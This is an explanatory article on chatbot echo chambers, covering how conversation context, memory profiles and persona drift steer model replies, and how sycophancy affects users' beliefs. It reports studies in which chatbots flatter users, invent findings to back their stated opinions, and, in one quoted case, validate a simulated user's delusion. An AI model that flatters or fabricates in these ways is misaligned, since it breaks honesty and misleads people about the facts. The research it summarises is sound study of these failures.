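# Do chatbot conversations create echo chambers? How context steers language model outputs

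## What an echo chamber is, and what a chatbot conversation consists of

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly hears views they already hold and seldom hears them challenged. For two decades writers used the term mostly for partisan news and social media. They now also use it for chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer typed messages in a running conversation. They worry that a user will bring an opinion to the chatbot, get it back in better prose, and leave surer of it. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Shomik Jain warns that people who talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource their thinking to it may end up in an echo chamber they cannot escape.

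### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and selective exposure

Journalists had used the echo chamber metaphor earlier, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought it into the debate about the internet. In *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein warned of the "Daily Me", a news package in which the reader has chosen every item in advance. In the essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he explained why such a package might change opinions as well as reading habits. His argument rests on group polarisation, in which like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing a question. Sunstein gives two explanations. A group that leans one way produces many arguments for its side and few against, so its members keep hearing new reasons to believe what they already believed. People also want the rest of the group to think well of them, so they shift towards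 whatever position seems dominant.

Sunstein was writing about groups, but a chatbot conversation has only one human. His point about lopsided arguments still applies easily, since a single conversation partner can also give six reasons for a view and one against. The point about reputation applies less well, because the user has no group whose approval they could lose.

Social scientists often use a stricter definition from a 2008 book by Jamieson and Cappella, in which an echo chamber is an enclosed media space that can both magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, uses this definition and points out that data from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an echo chamber, because the definition covers everything a person reads, watches and hears. Someone who reads only partisan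 newspapers but watches the BBC every evening, for example, hears their views magnified but is not insulated from rebuttal. Similarly, a transcript in which a chatbot agrees with everything is evidence of at most one part of an echo chamber.

A filter bubble is a narrowed supply of information caused by a recommender system, which is software that picks and orders existing items, such as posts or videos, to suit each user. The activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term, described it in *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 interview in The Marginalian, as a personal universe of information that personalised filters build for each user. He complained that the things people are likely to click on differ from the things they need to know. "Filter bubble" and "echo chamber" overlap, and many writers use them interchangeably, but "echo chamber" describes a person's situation without specifying what caused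 it, whereas "filter bubble" specifies a recommender system as the cause. How often recommender systems have this effect is disputed.

People can also narrow the information they receive through selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that fits what they already believe. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies in which participants could choose between material that supported their views and material that challenged them. It reports an average preference for supportive material of d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary), which psychologists consider moderate. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side close to one time in three. With a chatbot, users do much of this choosing through how they word their questions. For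 example, "why is the new road a bad idea?" can lead to a different answer than "what would the new road do?"

### What goes into a reply

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next. Software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. To train the model, a company adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of writing well.

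A model's context is all the text it is given before it answers, including the prompt, which is the message the user types. Suppose Ruth, who owns a shop on her town's main street, asks a chatbot whether the town should build a bypass. The context might open with a system prompt, in which the company that runs the chatbot instructs the model to be helpful and brief. A note might follow, saying that Ruth owns a shop and has argued against the bypass. Then come a local news article that the chatbot has just fetched from the web, the earlier conversation, and finally her question. If Derek, a commuter who sits in the town's traffic every morning, types the same question, the same model receives a different context.

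The model ordinarily carries nothing over from one message to the next, so the chatbot's software sends it the transcript again each time, with the new message at the end. Many recent chatbots also store details from past conversations, or a summary of the user called a memory profile, and add them to later chats. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) explains that many systems do not retrain the model on each user. They personalise each reply when the request comes in, using saved memories, custom instructions, past conversations and retrieved files. So a chatbot that seems to know Ruth well has usually just been given a note about her. A person or program chose what went into it, and an opinion she suggested once may be recorded there as a settled fact about her.

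A model produces text that coheres with its context, which can mean rebutting an opinion as well as agreeing with it. The writing that models learn from contains many rebuttals. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) therefore concludes too quickly from this design that a context full of one person's outlook should yield replies that elaborate the outlook and seldom correct it. Whether the model agrees or rebuts depends on the rest of the context and on a further stage of training.

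In that stage, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its replies score well with the second model. This turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stays civil. The assistant also picks up its raters' preferences, and raters like to hear that they are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) partly attributes chatbots' excessive agreeableness to such training.

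Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. For example, if a user writes that savings earning 2 percent a year will double in ten years and asks for comments on the plan, a sycophantic reply would praise the user's foresight instead of pointing out that doubling takes about 35 years. If the user had written 35 years, agreeing would be correct and not sycophantic, so counting how often a model agrees does not by itself measure sycophancy. On questions of value, what the situation warrants is harder to determine, and researchers have to choose a standard, such as how other people judge the same case.

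Another, less obvious form is perspective sycophancy, in which the model presents information from the user's viewpoint without openly endorsing it. An example would be a reply to Ruth that never mentions her opinion but discusses the bypass only in terms of lost trade.

### Four things a study might measure

Researchers disagree about echo chambers partly because they disagree about what to measure. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies of social media and found that a study's method largely predicted its result. Studies of who connects with whom often supported the idea of echo chambers, while studies of what people see across all their media tended to challenge it. Research on chatbots has the same problem, since there are at least four things it could measure.

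Studies of echo chambers can measure four things. The first is the information the user receives, including how many arguments there are on each side, which sources they come from and which facts are left out. The second is whether the model agrees with the user, in substance or in tone. Researchers can measure both of these from transcripts alone. The third is whether the user's belief changes in direction, strength or confidence, which researchers can measure only by questioning the user before and after the conversation. The fourth is whether users' views as a group move closer together or further apart, which requires answers from many users.

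Some definitions of the chatbot echo chamber combine several of these. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) defines it as a model repeatedly reinforcing a user's opinions over many turns, which gradually strengthens the user's initial stance. Its example is a model that tells a user that people do often propose cutting immigration to protect local jobs, then argues this more strongly as the conversation continues, although economic research gives a more mixed picture. The example describes what the model writes, but the definition also assumes that the user's stance grows stronger, which is a separate fact about the user.

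Ruth and Derek show how far the measures can come apart. Say that each rates the bypass from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), and that Ruth starts at 3 and Derek at 7. Each talks to the same chatbot for ten minutes. Ruth gets six arguments against the bypass and three for it; Derek gets six for and three against. By the first two measures the chatbot has sided with both of them. Their ratings afterwards could still go any of these ways:

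| What happens | Ruth | Derek | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Each learns something new from the other side | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Each hardens | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Ruth softens and Derek hardens | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Both end at one position | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The second row is possible because the number of arguments matters less than how many are new to the listener. Ruth may have heard all six arguments against the bypass at the shop counter, but never that through traffic keeps some of her customers away. When Ruth softens and Derek hardens, both have changed their minds, but the gap between them stays the same. In the last row, both end up further from the midpoint of 5 than they started, so both have become more extreme, yet they now agree completely.

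*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that parallels the second row. In it, 1,500 people worked through decision problems, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and said which way they leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann call a shrinking gap convergence and a growing one divergence. Their result shows that a slanted transcript is not enough to infer divergence, though it does not rule out harm on other topics or over longer periods.

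### Two meanings of "narrowing"

Writers who say that chatbots narrow people's views may mean entrenchment, in which users become more fixed in the views they already hold, or homogenisation, in which many users' views become more alike. Entrenchment would leave Ruth and Derek as far apart as before, or push them further apart. Homogenisation would shrink the town's range of opinion as users moved towards the position one popular model tends to express, and some residents would have to abandon their old views. A chatbot that flatters everyone is more likely to cause entrenchment, while a persuasive chatbot with consistent leanings is more likely to cause homogenisation.

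The literature does not always distinguish between opinions becoming entrenched and opinions becoming alike. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes belief entrenchment, in which opinions become harder to change despite contrary evidence, under the heading "Manufactured Consensus", though users entrenched in different opinions are no nearer to a consensus. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) likewise discusses the loss of viewpoint diversity together with personalised echo chambers. Sunstein's account of like-minded groups gives a reason to treat the two effects together, since the members of each group grow alike while the groups grow apart. That reason does not apply to one-to-one conversations, which involve no group.

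Entrenchment is also hard to detect with a rating scale. Ruth might answer 3 both before and after her conversation and still have become harder to persuade. To detect that, a researcher would have to ask how confident she is, or show her good evidence for the bypass after the conversation and record how much her rating changes.

### Compared with what?

Finding out whether chatbots narrow people's views requires comparing them with an alternative. A study can test whether people hold narrower views after a conversation with a language model than after a web search, time on a social media feed, a talk with a friend, or no chatbot use at all.

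Each comparison isolates something different. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot shows the effect of the conversation itself. People revise their first inclinations even when left alone, so a change between "before" and "after" may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore had some participants state a leaning and then decide without any chat. Comparing a chatbot with web search shows the effect of replacing a search, in which the user would have had to choose among several named sources. Comparing a chatbot with a feed contrasts software that composes new text around the user's own words with software that selects from items other people wrote.

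Friends flatter too, but people tend to forget to compare chatbots with them, perhaps because friends seem like the natural cure for a chatbot's flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users almost 50 percent more than other people do when judging the same situation, but people who judge a stranger's conduct may well be harsher than the stranger's friends would be. A chatbot that gives Ruth six arguments against the bypass and three for it is more one-sided than a council report that sets out both cases in full, but less one-sided than an evening with the other shopkeepers.

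## How the text of a conversation steers a model's answers

When Ruth and Derek get different answers to the same question, some of the difference comes from chance, because the software usually picks among the likely words partly at random, and the rest comes from the context.

Rent control, a legal limit on how much landlords may charge, is a convenient test topic because informed people disagree about it. Suppose Nadia, who rents a flat, wants to ask a chatbot whether her city should introduce it. She could ask only that question in a new chat. She could add that she thinks nothing else will keep people like her housed. She could ask after ten rounds of conversation in which she has complained about landlords and the chatbot has agreed with her. Or she could ask in a new chat to which the software has attached a memory profile: "Rents a flat. Strong supporter of rent control."

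### One word at a time

The context affects a reply by changing the probabilities that the model calculates for each next word. Suppose the reply has reached "On balance, rent control". If the message contains only the question, the model might give "hurts" a probability of 0.4 and "helps" 0.3, with the rest spread over other words. If the message also includes Nadia's opinion, the same weights might give "hurts" 0.2 and "helps" 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

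Each word that the software picks then affects the ones after it. After "helps", a likely continuation is "tenants who already have a flat", and an argument about landlords selling up becomes less likely. A small difference early in a reply can therefore grow into a different essay. If x is the context and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the words of the reply, then

P(reply | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

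The context appears in every factor, so it can tilt every word.

Nearly all current chatbots use a network design called the transformer. Its attention mechanism calculates, for each new word, how much weight to give each earlier piece of text. Something a user typed forty messages ago can still affect the next word, although more recent text may outweigh it.

Researchers use "in-context learning" for a change in a model's behaviour that comes from text in its context. Unlike training, it does not alter the model's weights, and it lasts only while the text remains in the context. If Nadia opens a new chat with memory switched off, her ten rounds of complaints in the earlier chat have no effect on the answer.

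### From the system prompt to the latest message

The system prompt usually comes first, and all four versions of Nadia's question would share it. A company could use it to tell the model to set out both sides of any disputed policy, but the model may follow that instruction less closely as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research in which models followed instructions less well in longer conversations and eventually returned to their default way of answering. One explanation it cites is that attention cannot strengthen the relevant instruction as competing text accumulates. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar change in style over 100 turns, in which models told to be cold became warmer and models told to be sarcastic became milder, each moving towards its own default. So the model might follow an instruction to give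 both sides less closely in Nadia's eleventh round than in her first. This would matter little if its training already makes it even-handed by default.

A memory profile often sits next to the system prompt or inside it. *Tailored to you* (2026) personalised models by adding either summaries of earlier conversations or a survey-based description of the user, with instructions to use this information but not to speculate further about the person. A commercial memory feature need not include that restriction, and without it, a profile entry such as "strong supporter of rent control" might also affect answers about taxes or policing. Memory is also less visible to users than custom instructions, the standing requests that they write themselves. Nadia would know what she had put in her custom instructions, but she might never have looked at her memory profile. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*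 (2025) compares these two ways of conveying a user's politics to ChatGPT.

If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds become part of the context too. The model writes the search query from the context it already has. If that context includes Nadia's opinion, the model might search for "benefits of rent control for tenants" instead of "effects of rent control" and get back pages about benefits. Her opinion would then influence the answer both directly and through the pages it helped select.

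The earlier turns contain the chatbot's replies as well as Nadia's messages, and those replies strongly influence its next answer. If the chatbot has agreed with her for ten rounds, agreeing again is a natural continuation of the transcript, just as another objection would be after ten rounds of objections. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models are more likely to repeat both refusals and sycophancy once these have occurred in a conversation. Whether a transcript becomes one-sided therefore depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's opinions.

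The new message comes last. Nadia's remark about keeping people housed gives the model an opinion it could endorse. It could also lead to perspective sycophancy, such as a reply that discusses sitting tenants but leaves out people looking for a flat.

### Context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how the effects of such text accumulate. They assume that training leaves a model able to continue a conversation as many different characters, such as a neutral adviser or a tenants' campaigner, and they call these possibilities latent concepts. Training sets the starting odds of each concept, and text in the context serves as evidence about which one applies. They call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in a concept, a term that implies nothing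 about conscious thought.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The odds of a concept are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, becomes addition, so the final log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the weight of the evidence.

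If every example in the context counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier experiments had found that each additional example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount, N^(−α), which gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, which is negative when training has made a behaviour unlikely. The number γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose force. To turn the result back into a probability:

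probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The two concepts are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero, which happens after

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

examples. To apply this to Nadia, let the concept be the tenants' campaigner, and count each round in which the chatbot goes along with her as one example. Take b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values chosen only to make the sums easy. The evidence is then the square root of N, and the crossover comes at 4² = 16 rounds. The last column of the table shows what happens if both b and γ are three times as large, so that training has set the model more firmly against the behaviour but each example also counts for more.

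| One-sided rounds (N) | Log-odds (b = −4, γ = 1) | Probability | Probability if b = −12, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Change can be slow and then sudden because the same amount of evidence moves the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −3 raises the probability by about 3 percentage points, while raising them from 0 to 1 raises it by 23. How abrupt the change looks from one round to the next depends on the values used. With the first set, it is fairly gradual. With the second, the probability is still only 0.05 after nine rounds but has reached 0.95 by the twenty-fifth. A user in that conversation would notice almost nothing for a long time and then see the answers change quickly,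 though no single message would be responsible.

The formula also suggests how the effects of a memory profile and a long conversation might combine, although Bigelow and colleagues did not test memory. Suppose the profile adds 1 to the log-odds. With the first set of values, it raises the probability in a new chat from 0.02 to 0.05, which Nadia would hardly notice. After ten one-sided rounds, the same profile raises it from 0.30 to 0.54 and brings the crossover forward from 16 rounds to 9. If this is right, a test that adds a profile to a single question could miss most of the profile's later effect.

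Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The statements came from sets designed to bring out particular personas, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Before each test question, the researchers placed up to 128 such questions in the context, each answered as the persona would. They then recorded the probability that the model's answer to the test question would match the persona.

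They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The pattern they added was associated with the persona. Within a moderate range, steering moved the log-odds up or down in proportion to its strength, regardless of the number of examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the formula's predictions for combinations it had not been fitted to had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

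This is good evidence that the formula describes average behaviour in that task, but much weaker evidence about Nadia's conversation. The three main models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, followed the same pattern but began to match the persona after only a few examples, so a crossover measured in one model can't be assumed to apply to another. A "yes" or "no" is also far easier to score than an essay on housing policy that may concede some points and dispute others.

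The biggest difference is that every example in the experiment supported the persona. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation implies that contrary examples would count against it. With the first set of values, if 16 examples split twelve to four, the evidence would be 8/√16 = 2 instead of 4, and the probability would be 0.12 instead of 0.50. On this account, a chatbot that disagreed with Nadia in one round out of four would make its own later agreement much less likely. But these experiments don't show whether a polite objection in a real chat has that large an effect.

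### What the text gives away about the user

Nadia's messages also contain clues about her age, her income and her politics. The model might infer these traits and adjust its answers to them, which researchers call implicit personalisation.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat 13B, an older open model. They had language models write thousands of conversations featuring users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from the model's activations. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. When 19 people tried the system, it identified their age, gender and education with 78 percent accuracy on average after six turns.

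Chen and colleagues also altered the activations to see whether the model's answers would change. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low in the activations, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The probes' high accuracy now looks less impressive because Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, got about the same accuracy, 92 to 98 percent, from a classifier trained only on short sequences of words from the same conversations. The invented users' lines revealed their traits, so a probe could succeed by picking up the wording. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. This objection doesn't apply to the Hawaii result, which came from altering the model's activations. That result shows that the model's answers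 can depend on such a signal when researchers amplify it, but not how strong the signal is in an ordinary chat.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in conditions closer to ordinary use. They used pairs of five-round conversations that were alike except that one contained hints about the user, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. At the end of each conversation, the model recommended five films. Hints that the user was Black, or was a child, shifted the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was white shifted them in none.

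The more the activations differed between the two conversations, the more the films tended to differ, with a correlation as high as 0.87. Removing the relevant pattern from the activations often weakened the effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally worked less well, and in one model it sometimes made matters worse, so users can't assume that a chatbot will disregard who they are when asked.

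However, the models may not have inferred the user's identity. A mention of Kwanzaa hints at identity but also introduces a topic, and a model that simply continued the topic would recommend different films too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

Evidence from Neplenbroek and colleagues suggests that a conversation's topic affects a model's answers more than the user's demographic group does. They took tens of thousands of real conversations from people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other demographic details, and added a question to the end of each, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. The answers differed very little between demographic groups. Where the average recommended salary differed significantly, the largest gap between groups was at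 most $571, and on yes-or-no questions it was at most 5 percentage points.

Answers differed far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000 in salary and up to 50 percentage points on the other questions. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven of the user's traits from a conversation. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always naming the most common group.

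Real conversations seem to contain fewer clues about the user than the ones researchers write, which would explain much of the gap between these results and the earlier ones. Political views may be easier to infer than other traits. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify people's political alignment from posts on Reddit and Debate.org, even when the discussion was not explicitly political. But people go to a debating site to express opinions, and a model that can infer someone's politics when asked does not necessarily use that inference when it answers a question about rent.

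For Nadia, the effect of topic may matter more than any guess about her identity. After ten rounds about evictions and bad landlords, a model can produce another answer about them without representing her as a tenant. That would be enough to cause perspective sycophancy, but it would be less dependable than deliberate flattery. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics often shifted the advice in unpredictable directions, so a model can be very sensitive to a conversation without moving towards the user's opinion.

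### When the assistant character slips

During a conversation, a chatbot can gradually move away from the character it was trained to have, which researchers call persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction in the space of activations that they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

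Lu and colleagues tested how ordinary conversation affects that position by having other models play users in chats of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. Messages associated with drift included emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular personal voice. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests for edits kept the models close to the assistant character.

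Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs several of the researchers, describes the models as steadily drifting away in such conversations. The measurements suggest that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said, rather than on drift that builds up by itself. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Drift could still look gradual, because users' messages may become more intense as a conversation goes on, partly in response to the model's own replies.

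One of Lu and colleagues' examples resembles the cases that make people worry about chatbots and delusions. A simulated user told Qwen 3 32B that the model was becoming conscious. The model hedged at first, but the user kept pushing and later mentioned that family members were worried. By then the model was far from its assistant character, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real."

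Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages with activation capping, which raises any activation that falls below a set threshold on the Assistant Axis back to that threshold. With capping, the model kept hedging and did not encourage the delusion. In two other replayed conversations, with simulated users in distress, it suggested that they seek support from other people instead of encouraging their isolation. Capping also left scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following largely intact. These replays show that the drift contributed to the bad replies, but three hand-picked conversations cannot show how often capping would help.

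Drifting away from the assistant character is also different from agreeing with the user. Nadia's chatbot could remain a professional assistant while giving her ten arguments for rent control and none against. None of the four kinds of conversation that Lu and colleagues simulated was political argument, so their results don't show whether her ten rounds would cause any drift.

Later work complicates the finding that coding keeps models stable. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected long sessions, often lasting hours, of people working with AI coding tools. They copied one session at 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model unrelated personal questions, such as its favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour, 17 of 23 models scored at least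 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the first measurement and did not keep growing.

Ding and colleagues used far longer sessions than Lu and colleagues' simulated chats and scored the models' answers instead of their activations, so both results can be right. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues had five families of models score answers from a larger set of sessions, the judges disagreed even on whether scores rose or fell on average. Newer models also varied widely in a test from September 2026, with a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6. The shift was mostly in the models' manner, and not in whether they agreed with the user. For example, a model that would normally say it has no favourite programming language might name Python.

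## Mathematical models of a user talking to an agreeable chatbot

Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when a chatbot's agreement would change a user's beliefs. In these models, the user and the chatbot both follow fixed rules. The models show what would happen if people reasoned in a particular way, not how real people behave. Most assume that the user applies Bayes' rule without error, so laziness and wishful thinking can't be the cause of any false belief the user ends up with.

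### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, set out to explain delusional spirals, in which a person grows more confident of a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. The user in their model is unsure about one yes-or-no question. Suppose Irene wonders whether a supplement improves memory, and that in fact it doesn't. Each round of her conversation has four steps:

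1. Irene states an opinion. She picks it at random in line with her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that the supplement works, she says that it works 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately finds two reports about the supplement. Each report is favourable with probability 3/5 if the supplement works and 2/5 if it doesn't.
3. The chatbot tells Irene what one of the reports found.
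4. Irene updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot has two strategies for the third step. Under the impartial strategy, it picks one of the reports at random and describes it accurately. Under the sycophantic strategy, it gives whatever answer most strengthens the opinion Irene has just stated, even if it has to invent a finding. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that it uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round. The chatbot isn't told whether the supplement works and has no goal of persuading her either way. If she voices doubts, the sycophantic strategy reinforces them.

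Chandra and colleagues first assume a naive user, who believes that the chatbot always picks its reports impartially. A favourable report is 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each favourable report multiplies Irene's odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. She starts at 50 percent confidence that the supplement works, or odds of 1. To reach 99 percent, or odds of 99, she must hear 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the false answer before the conversation ends.

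The danger comes from feedback. If p is Irene's confidence that the supplement works, the chance that the next report she hears is favourable is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

With an impartial chatbot this is always 0.4, so the reports steadily lead her to the truth. With a sycophantic one, a few early favourable reports make her more likely to say the supplement works, which brings more favourable reports.

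Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations at π = 1. When π = 1, the reports contain no information about the supplement, so Irene is equally likely to become sure of either answer.

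With 10,000 runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The model's rules also allow a direct calculation of the risk in a conversation that never ends, which gives a sense of the sizes involved:

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Chance of a favourable report when Irene is undecided | The same when she is 90% sure | Chance that she ever reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
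| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |

Invented evidence could mislead Irene even if it had nothing to do with her opinions. To separate this effect from that of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that sometimes makes up findings at random. This chatbot also caused some spirals, but the sycophantic one caused more at every value of π above zero.

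It is unclear where real chatbots would fall in this table. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025), which measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent in leading models of the time. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, notes that the models in those tests switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent of cases. The tests also measured how often models gave way when a user objected, which is different from inventing evidence in half of all replies.

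### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that cannot make things up. When sycophantic, it can only choose between the two real reports. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1. In an endless conversation, the risk falls from 31 to about 6 percent at π = 0.5, and from 50 to about 15 percent at π = 1.

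Selection alone can mislead Irene because the chatbot usually has a favourable report to choose. Even though the supplement doesn't work, at least one of any two reports will be favourable 64 percent of the time. If Irene keeps saying that it works, a chatbot that always flatters her will give her a favourable report in 64 percent of rounds without saying anything false, compared with 40 percent for an impartial chatbot.

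The other remedy is to warn the user. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the warned user knows both strategies but not how often the chatbot flatters. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then after each reply updates her estimate of π together with her belief about the supplement. If the reports keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that the chatbot is flattering her and gives its reports less weight.

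Spirals were much rarer for warned users at every level of sycophancy (π). They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upwards because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. A warned user who talks to a heavily sycophantic chatbot mostly stays about 50 percent sure that the supplement works, so she avoids the delusion but doesn't learn whether it works.

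When the remedies were combined, warned users still did better than naive ones, but they were misled more often by a truthful flattering chatbot than by one that invented findings. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented findings do.

The paper's title says that even ideal Bayesians can spiral, but the large effects all come from users who are wrong about the chatbot. Irene updates her beliefs correctly, but she assumes that a flattering chatbot is impartial. For the warned user, Bayes' rule limits the risk. When someone with accurate assumptions reaches 99 percent confidence, she is right at least 99 times in 100. Her risk of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, therefore can't exceed about 1 percent. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people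 use chatbots, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

Two other assumptions may make spirals easier in the model than in real life. Irene consults only the chatbot, and she treats every report as new evidence. A real user who heard the same argument for the fifth time would probably not multiply her odds by 1.5 again.

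### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths analyse a milder form of flattery, in which the chatbot picks its examples as though the user's guess were true. Suppose Irene is 60 percent sure that the supplement works. If she says that it works, the chatbot gives her a favourable report with probability 0.6, the same as if she were right. If she says that it doesn't, the probability is 0.4. Overall, the chance of a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A favourable report would raise her confidence to 69 percent and an unfavourable one would lower it to 50 percent. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.60, exactly where she began. An honest report would have lowered it to about 58 percent on average, because the supplement doesn't work.

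Batista and Griffiths prove that for any set of hypotheses, too, the average belief across many users is the same after the conversation as before it. But each person's belief keeps moving until they are nearly certain. Out of 100 users who started with the same belief as Irene, a long enough conversation would leave about 60 sure that the supplement works and 40 sure that it doesn't. These proportions would be the same if the supplement did work.

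They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, and test this with a sequence such as 8-10-12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule and doesn't help the player tell them apart. A sequence like 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong, because it fits the rule without going up by two.

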